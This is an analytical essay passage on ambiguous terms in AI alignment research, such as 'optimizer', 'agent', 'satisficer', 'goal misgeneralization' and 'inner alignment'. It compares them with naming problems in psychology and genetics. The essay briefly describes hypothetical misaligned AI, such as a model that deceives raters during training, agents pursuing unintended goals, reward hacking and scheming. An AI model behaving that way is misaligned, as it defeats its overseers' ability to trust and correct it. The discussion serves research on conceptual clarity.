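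Other readers agreed that the terms are suggestive but doubted that this matters much. Their main test case was Ajeya Cotra's argument that training could produce systems that pursue reward. Turner thought that without the word "reward", it would be harder to justify singling out that goal among the many a system might acquire. One reader replied that Cotra could replace "reward" with "thing that resulted in reinforcement" and the argument would still hold. This substitution follows Chalmers's method of barring the disputed word. Turner and the reader still disagreed after it, which suggests that part of their dispute is about how training works.

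The same reader objected to Turner's broader claim that much of the case for AI accidents comes down to word games, because evidence that a field's words are suggestive doesn't show that its arguments rely on the suggestions. The objection is sound, so somebody has to try the substitution on each argument separately.

Policing words also has drawbacks. One reader uses "expectation" to mean a weighted average, not an inner feeling of anticipation, and didn't want to prove it every time. This reader preferred to challenge a word only when somebody had used it to reason badly. Turner answered that this was already the usual practice, and that people had repeatedly made reasoning mistakes in conversation that matched the suspect words. Another reader described keeping two interpretations in mind while listening, the speaker's probable meaning and the reader's own, and objecting only if one of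 them made the argument fail. The reader said this works but takes so much concentration that it is basically impossible when tired. An easier habit is to ask for a typical example whenever someone says "optimizer".

### Whose interests does ambiguity serve?

While Turner describes researchers who mislead themselves, LaCroix and colleagues are more concerned with how researchers and companies mislead others. They call a word's ambiguity strategic when the speaker benefits from different audiences understanding the word differently. A company's announcement about "agents" suggests autonomy and initiative to customers and investors. If a critic objects, the company can say it only meant a loop that generates text, calls tools and repeats until it meets a stopping condition. LaCroix and colleagues call this "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslighting".

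On their account, using a term counts as glosslighting if the misunderstanding is foreseeable and institutions reward it, even if nobody intends to deceive. An evocative term can make a paper seem novel, distinguish a product from its competitors, give a journalist a story and attract investment. They therefore doubt that scare quotes or a footnote excuse an author who knows how the public will read the word.

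The strongest evidence they cite for such an incentive is a study by Tully and colleagues, who found that people who know less about AI are more receptive to it and suggested that companies might benefit from marketing to these people. This supports the claim that mystification can be profitable, but it doesn't show that ambiguous terms cause the mystification. The rest of the case is mostly chosen examples, with no count of how often authors switch between senses or retreat when challenged.

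Harm to the public also doesn't show that research goes more slowly. LaCroix and colleagues quote Rehak, who thinks that loaded terms are harmless when specialists talk among themselves. McDermott and Turner would disagree, since the people they describe were specialists. But LaCroix and colleagues also give an example of a loaded vocabulary that helped. Psychologists' studies of learning influenced reinforcement learning algorithms, which later gave neuroscientists an explanation of dopamine neurons. These neurons appear to signal the difference between expected and actual reward. Shared words made the exchange between the fields easier, including "learning", "policy" and "reward", a term Turner considers misleading.

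### Counting misleading names in psychology

Psychologists have studied misleading names more systematically than alignment researchers have. The jingle fallacy is assuming that two measures with the same name measure the same thing, and the jangle fallacy is assuming that two measures with different names measure different things. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, give examples from personality questionnaires. "I do unexpected things" and "I can never find anything" can both appear in measures of "orderliness", though the first concerns spontaneity and the second tidiness. "I finish whatever I begin" can serve as a measure of either "grit" or "conscientiousness".

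Psychology has many opportunities for confusion. Wulff and Mata report that the American Psychological Association's PsycTests database contains more than 38,000 constructs (the traits, abilities and attitudes that psychologists try to measure) and 43,000 measures, most of which researchers rarely use. In *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes*, Elson and colleagues (2023) found that 19 different tests in PsycTests are called "theory of planned behavior questionnaire", 15 are called "job satisfaction scale" and 11 are called "self-efficacy scale". They add that even researchers who use the same test often drop questions, reword them or change the scoring.

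In *Semantic embeddings reveal and address taxonomic incommensurability in psychological measurement* (2025), Wulff and Mata searched for both fallacies automatically. They took 459 personality scales, which contain 4,452 questionnaire items and carry 277 distinct labels, and proceeded as follows:

1. A language model turned every item and every label into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Averaging the items of a scale gave a representation of the scale's content.
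2. They checked the method against people's actual answers. For items the model had not seen in training, the predicted correlations between scales themselves correlated with the observed ones at about 0.63.
3. They set cut-offs for "same" and "different", on the assumption that there are between 5 and 100 distinct constructs. Roughly, the most similar 1% of pairs counted as the same and the least similar 80% as different.
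4. They flagged pairs of scales with similar labels and different content as possible jingle fallacies, and pairs with different labels and similar content as possible jangle fallacies.

This produced 340 jingle candidates and 164 jangle candidates. Two scales called "orderliness" had a similarity of only 0.3, where 1 means identical, because one asked about mess and the other about routine. But only 5.9% of the jingle candidates paired scales with the same construct name. Most paired scales with similar but not identical labels, such as "organization" and "orderliness".

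The method flagged 504 candidates among about 105,000 possible pairs of scales, or roughly one pair in 200. If labels bore no relation to content, the same cut-offs would flag something like 800 pairs of each kind, so the labels are informative on the whole. But 129 of the 277 labels were involved in at least one jingle candidate, so a psychologist is quite likely to come across one. The totals also change with the cut-offs, which Wulff and Mata call arbitrary but principled. Many of the jangle candidates have a simple explanation, since the paired scales shared an average of 3.8 items.

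Wulff and Mata then had an algorithm group the scales and relabel them. With 68 labels instead of 277, the number of candidates fell to 228. (They give the original total as 504 in one place and 540 in another, so the reduction is either 55% or 58%.) The reduction is less impressive than it sounds, because the algorithm chose the labels using the same similarities that determined the score. The exercise also revealed a trade-off between jingle fallacies, which merging labels tends to create, and jangle fallacies, which splitting them tends to create. Wulff and Mata warn against merging everything that looks similar. For example, feelings of stress and stress hormones may be related in meaning but still need separate measures.

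These figures show that names in psychology are often misleading, but they do not measure how much time or money psychologists have lost as a result. *Is a community still a community?* (2015) reports a survey of ecologists about the key terms of their field. No defining feature of any term won complete agreement, and support for individual features ranged from 0 to 82%. Similarly, the survey did not test whether ecologists who agreed on definitions made more progress.

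*Beyond redundancy* (2026) argues that psychologists have worried too much about jangle fallacies and too little about jingle fallacies, partly because standard statistical tests are good at detecting redundant measures. Alignment researchers who copied psychology's methods would need to watch for this bias. Most of the trouble with "agent", "optimizer" and "satisficer" comes from using one name for different things, and reducing the number of terms could make that worse.

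### Why a loose word served genetics well

Genetics prospered for a century without an agreed definition of its central term. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gene*, research produced many concepts of the gene, some of them contradictory. The botanist Wilhelm Johannsen introduced "gene" in 1909 as a word "completely free of any hypothesis" about what genes were made of or where they were. Thomas Hunt Morgan's group then used breeding experiments to work out the order of genes on fruit fly chromosomes, inferring that two genes were further apart the more often they became separated in the offspring. Morgan said in his Nobel address that for such experiments it made no difference whether a gene was a hypothetical unit or a material particle.

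The ambiguity could even be useful. Gouvêa and Brigandt, in *Conceptual Change*, discuss the historian Evelyn Fox Keller's account of "gene action", a phrase from the 1930s. "Action" could mean what a person or animal does on purpose, or the chemical activity of an enzyme. Geneticists did not know what a gene was or how it affected an organism's development, and the phrase hid both gaps. Keller argues that this let them work on the problems they could solve and set aside the ones they couldn't, and gave researchers in different areas a common framework. As biologists learned more about what different stretches of DNA do, they replaced "gene action" with "genetic program" and then "gene regulation".

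Geneticists also tried splitting "gene" into several terms. Seymour Benzer found that the units of hereditary material that function, recombine and mutate differ in size. He called "gene" a "dirty word" and proposed "cistron", "recon" and "muton" instead. His experiments allowed him to draw this distinction, which Johannsen could not have drawn in 1909, just as Newton could not have distinguished rest mass from relativistic mass.

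According to Gouvêa and Brigandt, the philosopher Rose Novick argues that philosophers of science who find a benefit in a loose concept have generally not shown that the benefit outweighs the harm, or that it is why the concept stayed loose. Novick thinks it more likely that ambiguity arises as a by-product when scientists extend a concept to new cases, and persists because removing it would be more trouble than it is worth. In Novick's view, ambiguity is usually a minor nuisance at worst, since people are good at working out a word's meaning from context. Scientists clarify their terms only when the confusion becomes serious. Biologists did so with "homology", which refers to a correspondence between parts that comes from common ancestry. For a while they also used the word for mere similarity between gene sequences, but they stopped once the risk of error had grown.

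Novick's argument gives some reason to expect that using one word for several notions does little to slow alignment research too, but the conditions that limited the harm in genetics hold less well in alignment. Morgan's colleagues could disagree about what a gene was and still get the same numbers from the same cross. Researchers who disagree about what an agent is often have no common experiment, and their definitions sometimes determine what they measure. The intended sense is also harder to tell from context, because the field is young and its members come from philosophy, biology and computer science, each with its own sense of "agent".

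Fixing definitions too early also has risks. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa argue in *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation* that scientific concepts guide the search for knowledge as well as label what people already know. They conclude that philosophical analysis alone cannot remove the ambiguity of "neural representation", and that progress also requires experiments. Similarly, in AI, nobody could have said whether a signal that suppresses a competing route counts as search until researchers found such a signal in the Sokoban network.

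### What would a study of alignment have to count?

Nobody appears to have measured whether ambiguous terms slow alignment research. The evidence consists of worked examples, personal testimony such as Turner's 3,000 hours, and figures on confusing names in other sciences, which don't measure the harm those names cause. Stotz, Griffiths and Knight (2004), in *How Biologists Conceptualize Genes*, used a questionnaire to test philosophers' claim that biologists in different fields think of genes differently, and found tentative support for it. A study of alignment researchers could start the same way, with questions about cases where the notions give different answers, such as whether a thermostat or a chess network without search is an optimizer.

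That would show how much usage varies. To estimate the cost, researchers would have to count other things:

- Papers that use a term in one sense in the abstract and measure it in another. At least two people should classify each paper independently, so that the study can report how often they agree.
- Arguments whose conclusions no longer follow when the term has a single sense throughout.
- Later papers that rely on a result in the wrong sense, or prove it again under another name without citing it.
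- Hours that people spend on disputes that turn out to be verbal, as much of the thread about satisficers did.
- Benefits of the shared word, such as collaborations and citations between fields, and the time it takes to write and police definitions.

Even a common mistake may waste less time than it would take to prevent. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 papers switch senses, that five of those switches mislead later researchers, and that each of the five wastes 200 hours, for a total of 1,000 hours. If adding careful definitions took two hours per paper, adding them to all 1,000 papers would take 2,000 hours, twice as many as it could save. With 20 harmful switches instead of five, the definitions would save 4,000 hours, twice as many as they took to write. One of Turner's critics argued that a field's success depends much more on its best work than on its typical work. If that is right, the study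 should give extra weight to mistakes that affect the best work.

An experiment could give better evidence on whether using one word for several notions slows research than comparing progress before and after a field splits a term. Fields tend to split terms when confusion is at its worst, so things might have improved anyway. In the experiment, researchers would read the same flawed argument about agents, but a randomly chosen half would get a version that marks the senses as agent₁ and agent₂. The experimenters would record how many people in each group found the flaw and how long it took. They would also need to include some sound arguments, since subscripts might make readers suspicious of every argument.

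## What became of earlier attempts to rename alignment terms?

Nobody seems to have run such an experiment, but alignment researchers have tried to change their vocabulary several times. Those attempts are better evidence of which revisions a field will accept than of whether revision helps, since people can adopt a bad term and ignore a good one.

### "Mesa-optimizer" and "malign generalization"

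"Mesa-optimizer" replaced an earlier term, "optimization daemon". It means a trained model that itself searches for options that score well on an internal objective. In a footnote to *Risks from Learned Optimization*, Hubinger and colleagues called the earlier framework potentially misleading and hoped to replace it, partly because "daemon" had humanlike connotations. "Mesa-optimizer" caught on despite its obscure prefix. Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022), written for a wide audience, had to explain that "mesa" is the opposite of "meta".

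In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Matthew Barnett (2019) argued that the definition of the new term "mesa-optimizer" excludes humans, who were supposed to be the prime example, as well as failures it ought to cover. He imagined a maze of keys and chests where a network is rewarded for opening chests. Going to the nearest key is a good habit in training, and a simple network can do it without search, by following a wall until a key comes into sight. If the network keeps collecting keys when it no longer needs them, its training has gone wrong in the way that worried Hubinger and colleagues, but the network isn't a mesa-optimizer because it doesn't search.

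Barnett preferred "malign generalization", a phrase that Hjalmar Wijk had borrowed from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and given a slightly different meaning. It covers any system that is trained to do one thing but does another in deployment, with results worse than if it had failed completely.

Mikulik agreed that the term "mesa-optimizer" carries too many assumptions, but thought "malign generalization" carries too few, because it doesn't mention goals. Mikulik wanted a name for the gap between the goals a system ends up with and the criterion used to select the system, without any claim about search. Another reader defended the original concept with a story about two prisoners. Alice thinks only about escape, while Bob lives like any other inmate for 23 hours a day and plans a breakout in the remaining hour. The guards should worry about Bob nearly as much as about Alice, so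 the reader argued that a system might be dangerous even if explicit optimization explains only a small part of its behavior. Shah replied that the definition still affects which remedies people try. Someone who expects an explicit objective will look for it in the network's weights, which won't work if a dangerous system doesn't have one.

"Malign generalization" doesn't seem to have caught on. When other researchers ran Barnett's test, they reported the result under a different name.

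### How "goal misgeneralization" spread

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested them in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless. In a better-known experiment, they trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made this failure much less common.

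*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a workshop version by Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey, called its results "objective robustness failures". The later version used "goal misgeneralization" instead, a term taken from *Goal Misgeneralization* by Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022).

Each paper has its own definition. For Langosco and colleagues, a policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and its behaviour $\tau$ satisfies, on average,

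$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

The left-hand side is the probability of that behaviour if the system is pursuing some reward function, and the right-hand side is its probability if the system is carrying out an arbitrary policy. Shah and colleagues require that the system's behaviour fit an unintended goal and that the system be capable of the intended one, meaning that a little tuning would get it to pursue that goal well. They don't require reinforcement learning, internal search or an internal representation of a goal.

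Suppose the agent runs past the coin, which lies on a high ledge that the agent could not learn to climb to without extensive retraining. Langosco and colleagues' definition can still count this as goal misgeneralization, but Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure.

Shah and colleagues also extended the idea to language models. They gave a model ten examples of arithmetic problems with two unknowns, in which it had to ask the user for the missing values. They then asked it for 6 + 2, and it asked "What's 6?" before answering.

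Researchers now use the term "goal misgeneralization" routinely. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that the failure can occur when training approximately maximizes average reward, but not when training approximately minimizes the largest shortfall from the best achievable result in any level. If the coin is out of place in 1% of levels, an agent that ignores it loses at most about 1% of the average reward, but it loses all the available reward in those levels. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists goal misgeneralization among the ways language-model agents fail. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) applies the term to a model that learned to choose answer A because A was always correct in training. That paper repeats the coin example, as do *Institutional AI* (2026) and *Superintelligent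 Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*.

"Mesa-optimizer" is still used alongside the newer term. Kapelko proposes a way to detect mesa-optimizers, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) teaches the word in nearly its original sense. The prefix also has an engineering use. *MesaNet* (2025) describes a "Mesa layer", a network component that makes each prediction by solving a small optimization problem. The layer's designers build in the optimizer, and training determines only what it optimizes. The field now roughly separates the two terms, using "mesa-optimizer" for search inside a model and the newer term for behaviour directed at the wrong goal.

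In *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (2023), Nate Soares also criticizes the newer term, because it lumps together two problems. In the first, an AI cares about "happiness" but means something different by it, and ends up drugging everyone. In the second, an AI never cared about happiness and only seemed to because its other goals happened to balance out that way in training. Soares thinks "misgeneralization" fits the second case especially badly. He compares it to primates inventing condoms, who aren't misapplying the concept of genetic fitness because they never had it.

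Defenders of the term "goal misgeneralization" answered that "mis" refers to a departure from what the programmer wanted, as when software "misbehaves". Someone who had worked on Langosco and colleagues' paper said that an AI rewarded for making people happy that ends up drugging them is not an example of goal misgeneralization, because drugging people might still earn it a high reward. The same person called the paper's definition "flawed in many ways". A reader suggested "malgeneralization", then worried that people would take it as short for "malicious generalization".

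### The drift of "inner" and "outer" alignment

Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 paper also introduced "inner alignment". In the strict sense, inner alignment means that a mesa-optimizer's objective matches the objective it was trained on, while outer alignment means that the training objective matches what people want. Barnett's key-collecting network can't be inner misaligned in this sense, because it has no mesa-objective, but many people called any such failure "inner misalignment" anyway.

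Evan Hubinger tried to restore the strict sense of "inner alignment" in *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020). He proposed the name "objective robustness" for the broad problem, in which a system's abilities carry over to new situations but its objective doesn't, and kept "inner alignment" for the special case of mesa-optimizers. He had to revise the post after a reader noticed that it defined "intent alignment" and "outer alignment" in terms of each other. Shah welcomed the clarity but said he usually used the terms differently. Langosco and colleagues used "objective robustness" for a while, then abandoned it.

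Others proposed new definitions. In *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022), Richard Ngo classified failures by their main cause, calling them outer if they are due to incorrect training rewards and inner if they are due to how the system generalizes.

*Pop quiz* (2023) describes Shah's next step, a test of how consistently people apply the terms. More than ten full-time alignment researchers considered an AI that writes changes to computer code and earns reward when people approve them. In training, people approve only useful changes. After deployment, the AI forces people to spend all day approving useless ones. A majority called this outer misalignment. Shah then added that the AI had written useful code in training only to trick people, and almost everyone called this version inner misalignment. But the first version is the same story with less information, so if the second is clearly inner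 misalignment, the first can't be clearly outer.

The quiz was small and informal, and participants quickly changed their minds once they discussed it. One reader also defended the pattern of answers, arguing that the first story is *probably* outer misalignment until one hears about the deception. Shah doubted that this explained the results, and suspected that people say "outer" when a story is about training and "inner" when it is about the model's thinking. Shah recommended replacing both terms with phrases such as "feedback quality" and "data distribution".

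Alex Turner objected to the strategy behind the terms "inner alignment" and "outer alignment", so better definitions would not answer the criticism. According to *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem* (2023), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Turner argued against trying to capture what people want in a training objective and then getting the AI to care only about that objective.

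Some writers have moved on. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* uses "goal misspecification" as its main term and mentions "outer alignment" failure as another name for it. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (2025) lists the inner/outer distinction as one scheme among several and prefers to divide the field into work on behaviour and work on internal representations. But the old pair remains common, and its meaning varies:

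- *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) first describes inner alignment loosely, as a system's actual achievement of its training objectives, and then gives the strict definition.
- *The NordDRG AI Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025) defines inner alignment as whether the "learned optimiser" pursues the specified objective, and cites both Hubinger's group, who require search, and Shah's, who don't.
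- *Misaligned by Design* (2025) uses the pair for two stages of classification. The outer problem is learning how probable each class is, and the inner one is turning those probabilities into predictions that reflect the costs of mistakes.

Even one of the people who introduced the term couldn't get others to use it in its strict sense, which fits well with Cappelen's doubt that anyone can control what a word means.

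### What should "alignment" mean?

Paul Christiano proposed a narrow definition of "alignment". An AI, A, is aligned with an operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." An aligned AI can therefore fail at what H wants, or succeed at something wicked. The definition also doesn't specify why A is trying, so it covers both an AI that shares H's values and a paperclip maximizer that works for H to earn money for paperclips. Someone who thinks AI systems and people can get along by trading may therefore consider alignment much easier than someone who thinks their values must match.

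Many people use "alignment" more broadly, for making AI good. One proposal was to replace the word with two others: "aimability", for getting AI to do what its creator or user intends, whether good or bad, and "goalcraft", for working out which goals lead to the best outcomes. The proposer complained that most technical work is on aimability, and that people neglect the choice of goals when it has no separate word. In the proposer's Twitter polls, respondents split fairly evenly between the two meanings. Neither new word seems to have become common. Jha and colleagues list several recent offshoots of "alignment", including "thick", "socioaffective" and "decolonial" alignment, but not these two.

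A related argument is for keeping the word "alignment" but separating it from AI's moral conduct. It rests on the prediction that people with obedient AI systems will mostly use them to get richer and will spend the proceeds on themselves. American household spending in 2019 supports this a little, since only about 3% went on gifts and charity. The prediction that aligned AI will serve mostly selfish ends may well be true, but it would be contradictory if "aligned" meant "good for the world". Defenders of that broader meaning answer that it reminds AI companies of obligations beyond giving customers what they want. One defender conceded that they had apparently lost the argument about usage.

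It is not clear that anyone has won it. Jha and colleagues find three ideals under the one word, which differ in what people are trying to align as well as in the standard they apply:

- Task reliability: a system does what its developers or users want it to do.
- Social judiciousness: a system, in the setting where people use it, does not create or worsen harmful social trends.
- Takeover avoidance: a highly capable system does not optimize for outcomes that people would not want, such as its own control of the world.

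Jha and colleagues argue that these ideals compete. A recommender system that maximizes clicks, as its designers intended, may be reliable but make society more polarized. Making a model less likely to make things up could limit misinformation, but might also give a scheming model a more accurate picture of its situation. The first conflict is familiar, but the second is a conjecture that Jha and colleagues list as a question for future experiments. They recommend that researchers specify what they are aligning and to what, and that conferences assign reviewers accordingly.

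Definitions of "misalignment" vary in the same way. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) distinguishes between departing from a specified target and causing harm, and notes that recent definitions from OpenAI and the evaluation group METR count unauthorized behaviour as misaligned whether or not it does damage. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by contrast, counts a system as misaligned only if it knowingly causes harm against its developers' intent. An agent that breaks into a computer without permission but damages nothing is misaligned under the OpenAI and METR definitions, but apparently not under DeepMind's.

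Großmann warns against judging alignment by results alone. If an AI had invented the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2000, nobody would have called that AI misaligned. Under a standard based on consequences, though, it would count as misaligned in hindsight if Transformers later caused a disaster.

### What do the successful terms have in common?

| Proposal | New experiment? | Explicit definition? | Influential paper? | Usage in 2025–26 |
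|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mesa-optimizer" for "optimization daemon" | No | Yes | Yes | Common |
| "Malign generalization" for "mesa-optimizer" | No | Loose | No | Rare |
| "Goal misgeneralization" for "objective robustness failure" | Yes | Yes, two | Yes | Common |
| Strict "inner alignment", with "objective robustness" for the broad sense | No | Yes | No | One sense among several |
| Avoiding "inner" and "outer" | A small quiz | Not needed | No | Some writers do |
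| "Aimability" and "goalcraft" for "alignment" | No | Yes | No | Rare |

A term's length does not seem to matter much. "Malign generalization", "objective robustness failure" and "goal misgeneralization" all have eight syllables, but only the last became common, and the two-syllable "goalcraft" did not catch on. An explicit definition isn't enough to make a term succeed. "Mesa-optimizer" succeeded without a new experiment. The two terms that caught on both came with influential research papers, including *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which adopted "goal misgeneralization" soon after the term was introduced. A plausible explanation is that people who build on a paper's definition or experiment need a way to refer to it, and the easiest is to use its name. The frequent retelling of the coin experiment fits this explanation.

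Six cases can't establish it. If two of the six had caught on at random, there would be a 1 in 15 chance that they were the two with influential papers, but a search through several features is likely to find one that fits this well. A paper's influence is also partly a result of its term's success, since papers become influential when people take up their ideas and words. And the cases aren't independent. Shah took part in the debate over "malign generalization", helped define its successful rival and wrote the quiz, while Hubinger helped introduce both "mesa-optimizer" and "inner alignment".

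Jha and colleagues' recommendation to use qualified terms, such as "preference alignment", is too recent to judge. Like "mesa-optimizer", it came with a paper and definitions but no experiment. But companies, journalists and legislators already use "alignment" for their own purposes, a difficulty that "mesa-optimizer" did not face.

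## Which of these words should be kept, split or dropped?

A new name for an alignment term is worth proposing only if it comes with a better definition, and researchers disagree about how to judge whether a definition is better.

### How should researchers choose a definition?

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, considered two ways to clarify goal-directedness. One was to start from intuitions about which systems have goals, build a definition that fits those intuitions, then see whether it supports the arguments about AI risk. The other was to start from those arguments and work out what property they depend on. Shimi gave up on the second after trying it on Steve Omohundro's claim that goal-directed AI systems will tend to improve themselves. The claim seemed to assume only that a goal-directed system does things that help it reach its goal, which was the ordinary idea Shimi was trying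 to make precise.

Richard Ngo doubted that agency is a precise concept. Nobody has a formal definition of tables or democracy, and he expected agency to be no different. He suggested treating it as a loose cluster of traits and studying the ones that matter. For example, dangerous AI systems would probably make long-term plans. Researchers could ask what kind of thinking leads to such planning, which traits add a lot to the danger but little to what the system can do, and how to train a system without those traits.

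Shimi still thought that there was probably a core concept, which people could adapt to different purposes. Shimi's model was the computer scientist Joseph Halpern's work on knowledge and causation. Halpern formalizes the idea behind a set of puzzle cases, then adapts the formal version to a particular problem, even if the result seems odd compared with ordinary usage. By the end, little disagreement about method remained. Shimi admitted that the distinction between the two approaches had been shaky, and accepted that a definition may violate some intuitions if it works for the arguments about risk.

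These words may differ in whether their senses share a core. Most measures of goal-directedness compare what a system does with what would serve some goal, but the four senses of "agent" share little except perceiving and acting, which a motion-sensitive light switch also does. So Shimi's approach looks better suited to "goal-directed" and Ngo's to "agent".

Another strategy, Gomez-Lavin's, is to keep a word and map its operational definitions. *Dirty concepts in AI alignment discourses and some guesses* recommends this for "agency" and predicts that the definitions will improve as people state them. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, have made a start with an online compendium that sorts existing tests of AI agents under five dimensions: interaction with the environment, learning, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour and coherence over time. Such a map shows what each test measures,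 but it doesn't show which test a given argument needs.

*Metaphysical Concepts in AI Should Be Judged by Their Consequences* (2026) argues that a concept should be judged by the research it makes possible, and that asking which definition is the true one is a mistake. When a word causes confusion, it recommends separating the meanings and inventing an experiment for each. For example, people disagree about whether language models have "world models". "World" could mean the physical world or a game, and "model" could mean an ability to predict what happens next or an internal representation that a probe can read. To test for prediction of the physical world, researchers could ask a language model to predict the results of physical experiments that were not in its training data. To test for an internal representation of a game, they could use a probe to look for the game's state. This is a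 good way to generate experiments, but a concept can make research possible and still mislead people, as "reward" has if Turner is right.

Grote and Huang (2026), in *Fixing Foundational Concepts in Machine Learning*, distinguish several jobs a concept might do: unify results, explain observations, guide the development of new methods, help people choose a model, or support regulation. A concept may do well at one job and badly at another. "Attention", a term from psychology, inspired the network design behind today's language models, although the mechanism has little in common with human attention. Borrowed terms do more harm when people use them to judge what a system can do. "Robustness" fails to unify results because some researchers mean resistance to deliberately altered inputs and others mean coping with ordinary changes in the data. "Interpretability" ought to help people decide which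 models are acceptable in, say, a criminal court, but covers so many properties that Krishnan (2020) proposed dropping it and naming the properties instead.

Grote and Huang argue that a revised concept will catch on only if it covers roughly the same things as the old one and people can measure or implement it. François Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills spread widely thanks to a benchmark that became a million-dollar competition. "Mesa-optimizer" is a partial counterexample, since the term caught on years before anyone found a good candidate for one inside a neural network. Grote and Huang also warn that a revision may help with one job but hinder another, so the best choice for a word depends on where people use it.

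### Five proposals

The table applies the five-step procedure to each word. The labels are proposals, and nobody has tested whether they help.

| Word | Senses, and the job each does | Separating case | Proposal and candidate labels | Strongest case against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficing | Taking the first acceptable option (saves search); accepting anything above a threshold (permits restraint); capping utility (removes the appeal of long shots); maximizing until done (ends the task); weighing search costs (avoids wasted effort) | A tiny chance of an astronomical number of paperclips, or nine for certain | Split: "first-acceptable search", "threshold satisficer", "capped maximizer", "stopping maximizer", "cost-sensitive searcher" | Formulas already separate the senses, without five names to learn |
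| Mild optimization | Limiting search, outcomes, departures from trusted behaviour, side effects or the goal (each blocks a different route to extremes) | A plan that takes a minute to find and fills the galaxy with pink cars | Keep for the aim, but name the limit when describing a method: "search-limited", "low-impact" | The list of limits may be incomplete, and labels would make it look finished |
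| Optimizer | Reaching improbable results (measures an effect); returning to a target after disturbances (predicts robustness); searching internally (explains how a system chooses) | Two programs that always answer 3, one by algebra and one by trying every number | Split: "*n* bits above a stated default", "optimizing system", "internal searcher" | Behaviour does the damage, whatever the mechanism |
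| Goal-directed | Behaving as a goal would predict (helps forecasting); using one's full ability (separates lack of effort from lack of skill); keeping a goal under pressure (shows how long it lasts) | Two systems that choose correctly 70% of the time, one through poor judgement and one through lack of effort | Keep, but state the goal and the measure: "predictability", "effort" or "persistence" towards a goal | A score with a named goal may look more objective than it is |
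| Agent | Perceiving and acting (general theory); maintaining oneself (biology); acting for reasons (explanation and blame); carrying out tasks with tools (describes a product) | A coding agent, which perceives, acts and uses tools but doesn't maintain itself | Keep for the textbook sense and for products; in arguments about risk or blame, name the property instead | A familiar word connects several fields, and laws may need one |

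The case for splitting is strongest for "satisficing", because its senses imply different actions and people in alignment debates have already confused them. Economists can go on using the bare word for Simon's rule, since their readers know what they mean. The list of senses could easily grow. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* begins with agents that make the expected value of some variable *equal* to a target. If the target is nine paperclips, a plan that yields twelve would suit a threshold satisficer but not this kind of agent, so calling both satisficers would hide the difference.

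"Mild optimization" can stay as the name of an aim. Grote and Huang point out that "fairness" unites a research community with its own conferences, even though its members define fairness in many ways. "Mild optimization" can do the same for a smaller group of researchers. Calling a particular method "mild" is ambiguous, however, because a KL penalty and a quantilizer both keep a system close to trusted behaviour but allow very different probabilities of a rare catastrophe.

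Shah's objection to "optimizer" in the table is serious, because a label about search could draw attention away from systems that pursue the wrong goal without searching. But "goal misgeneralization" already covers those systems, so researchers can use "internal searcher" for a claim about mechanism. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) recommends choosing terms that avoid unproven connotations, clashes with other definitions, and confusion with related concepts. "Internal searcher" does better than "optimizer" on the first two but less well on the third, because researchers have disagreed about whether the Sokoban network's way of discarding routes is a search or only a plan.

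"Goal-directed" should be kept, but accompanied by a measurement. Instead of calling a model highly goal-directed, an evaluator could report that, on a block-stacking task, the model achieved 60% of the improvement over chance that its abilities allowed. This figure depends on the evaluator's model of the task, and Rajcic and Søgaard might object to that, but a reader can see that model of the task and dispute it.

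Bent proposes keeping the word "agent" but restricting it to systems that change their environment in a lasting and observable way, pursue goals through several steps of planning, and maintain a representation of their environment that persists between interactions. Systems that qualify then receive a rating of threshold, intermediate or advanced on each of the five dimensions. A standard robot vacuum cleaner qualifies, with intermediate ratings for coherence over time and autonomy and lower ratings for the rest.

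The vacuum cleaner also meets one of two definitions that Lassiter and Bent quote from AI companies, but not the other. OpenAI's covers "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which includes a machine that cleans the floor unattended. Anthropic's requires a language model that directs its own processes and use of tools, and an ordinary vacuum cleaner has no language model.

Bent's definition would make papers easier to compare, but it doesn't fit alignment arguments well. It requires goals that adapt to the environment rather than fixed targets. Taken literally, this excludes the paperclip maximizer, whose goal never changes. One of Bent's examples, a warehouse system that keeps its main goal and adjusts its approach, suggests a looser reading that would include the paperclip maximizer. Still, a definition should make clear whether the field's best-known example qualifies.

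Naming the property avoids this problem. "Only agents can resist being switched off" becomes "Only systems that can affect their surroundings can resist being switched off", which is clearly not a claim about organisms. The same advice applies to products. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which people using AI agents were unsure what the agents could do, and some did not know when to take over. A list of what the product does without asking would probably have helped them more than a better definition of "agent".

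Getting everyone to drop the word "agent" is hopeless. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings warned in 1995 that it might become a "noise term", and people have used it more and more since.

### One argument in the split vocabulary

A LessWrong reader could easily pick up something like this argument: satisficers are as dangerous as maximizers; this system satisfices; so it is dangerous. The site's entry on satisficers defines them as aiming for a set level of utility and links to a video on why they "are still dangerous".

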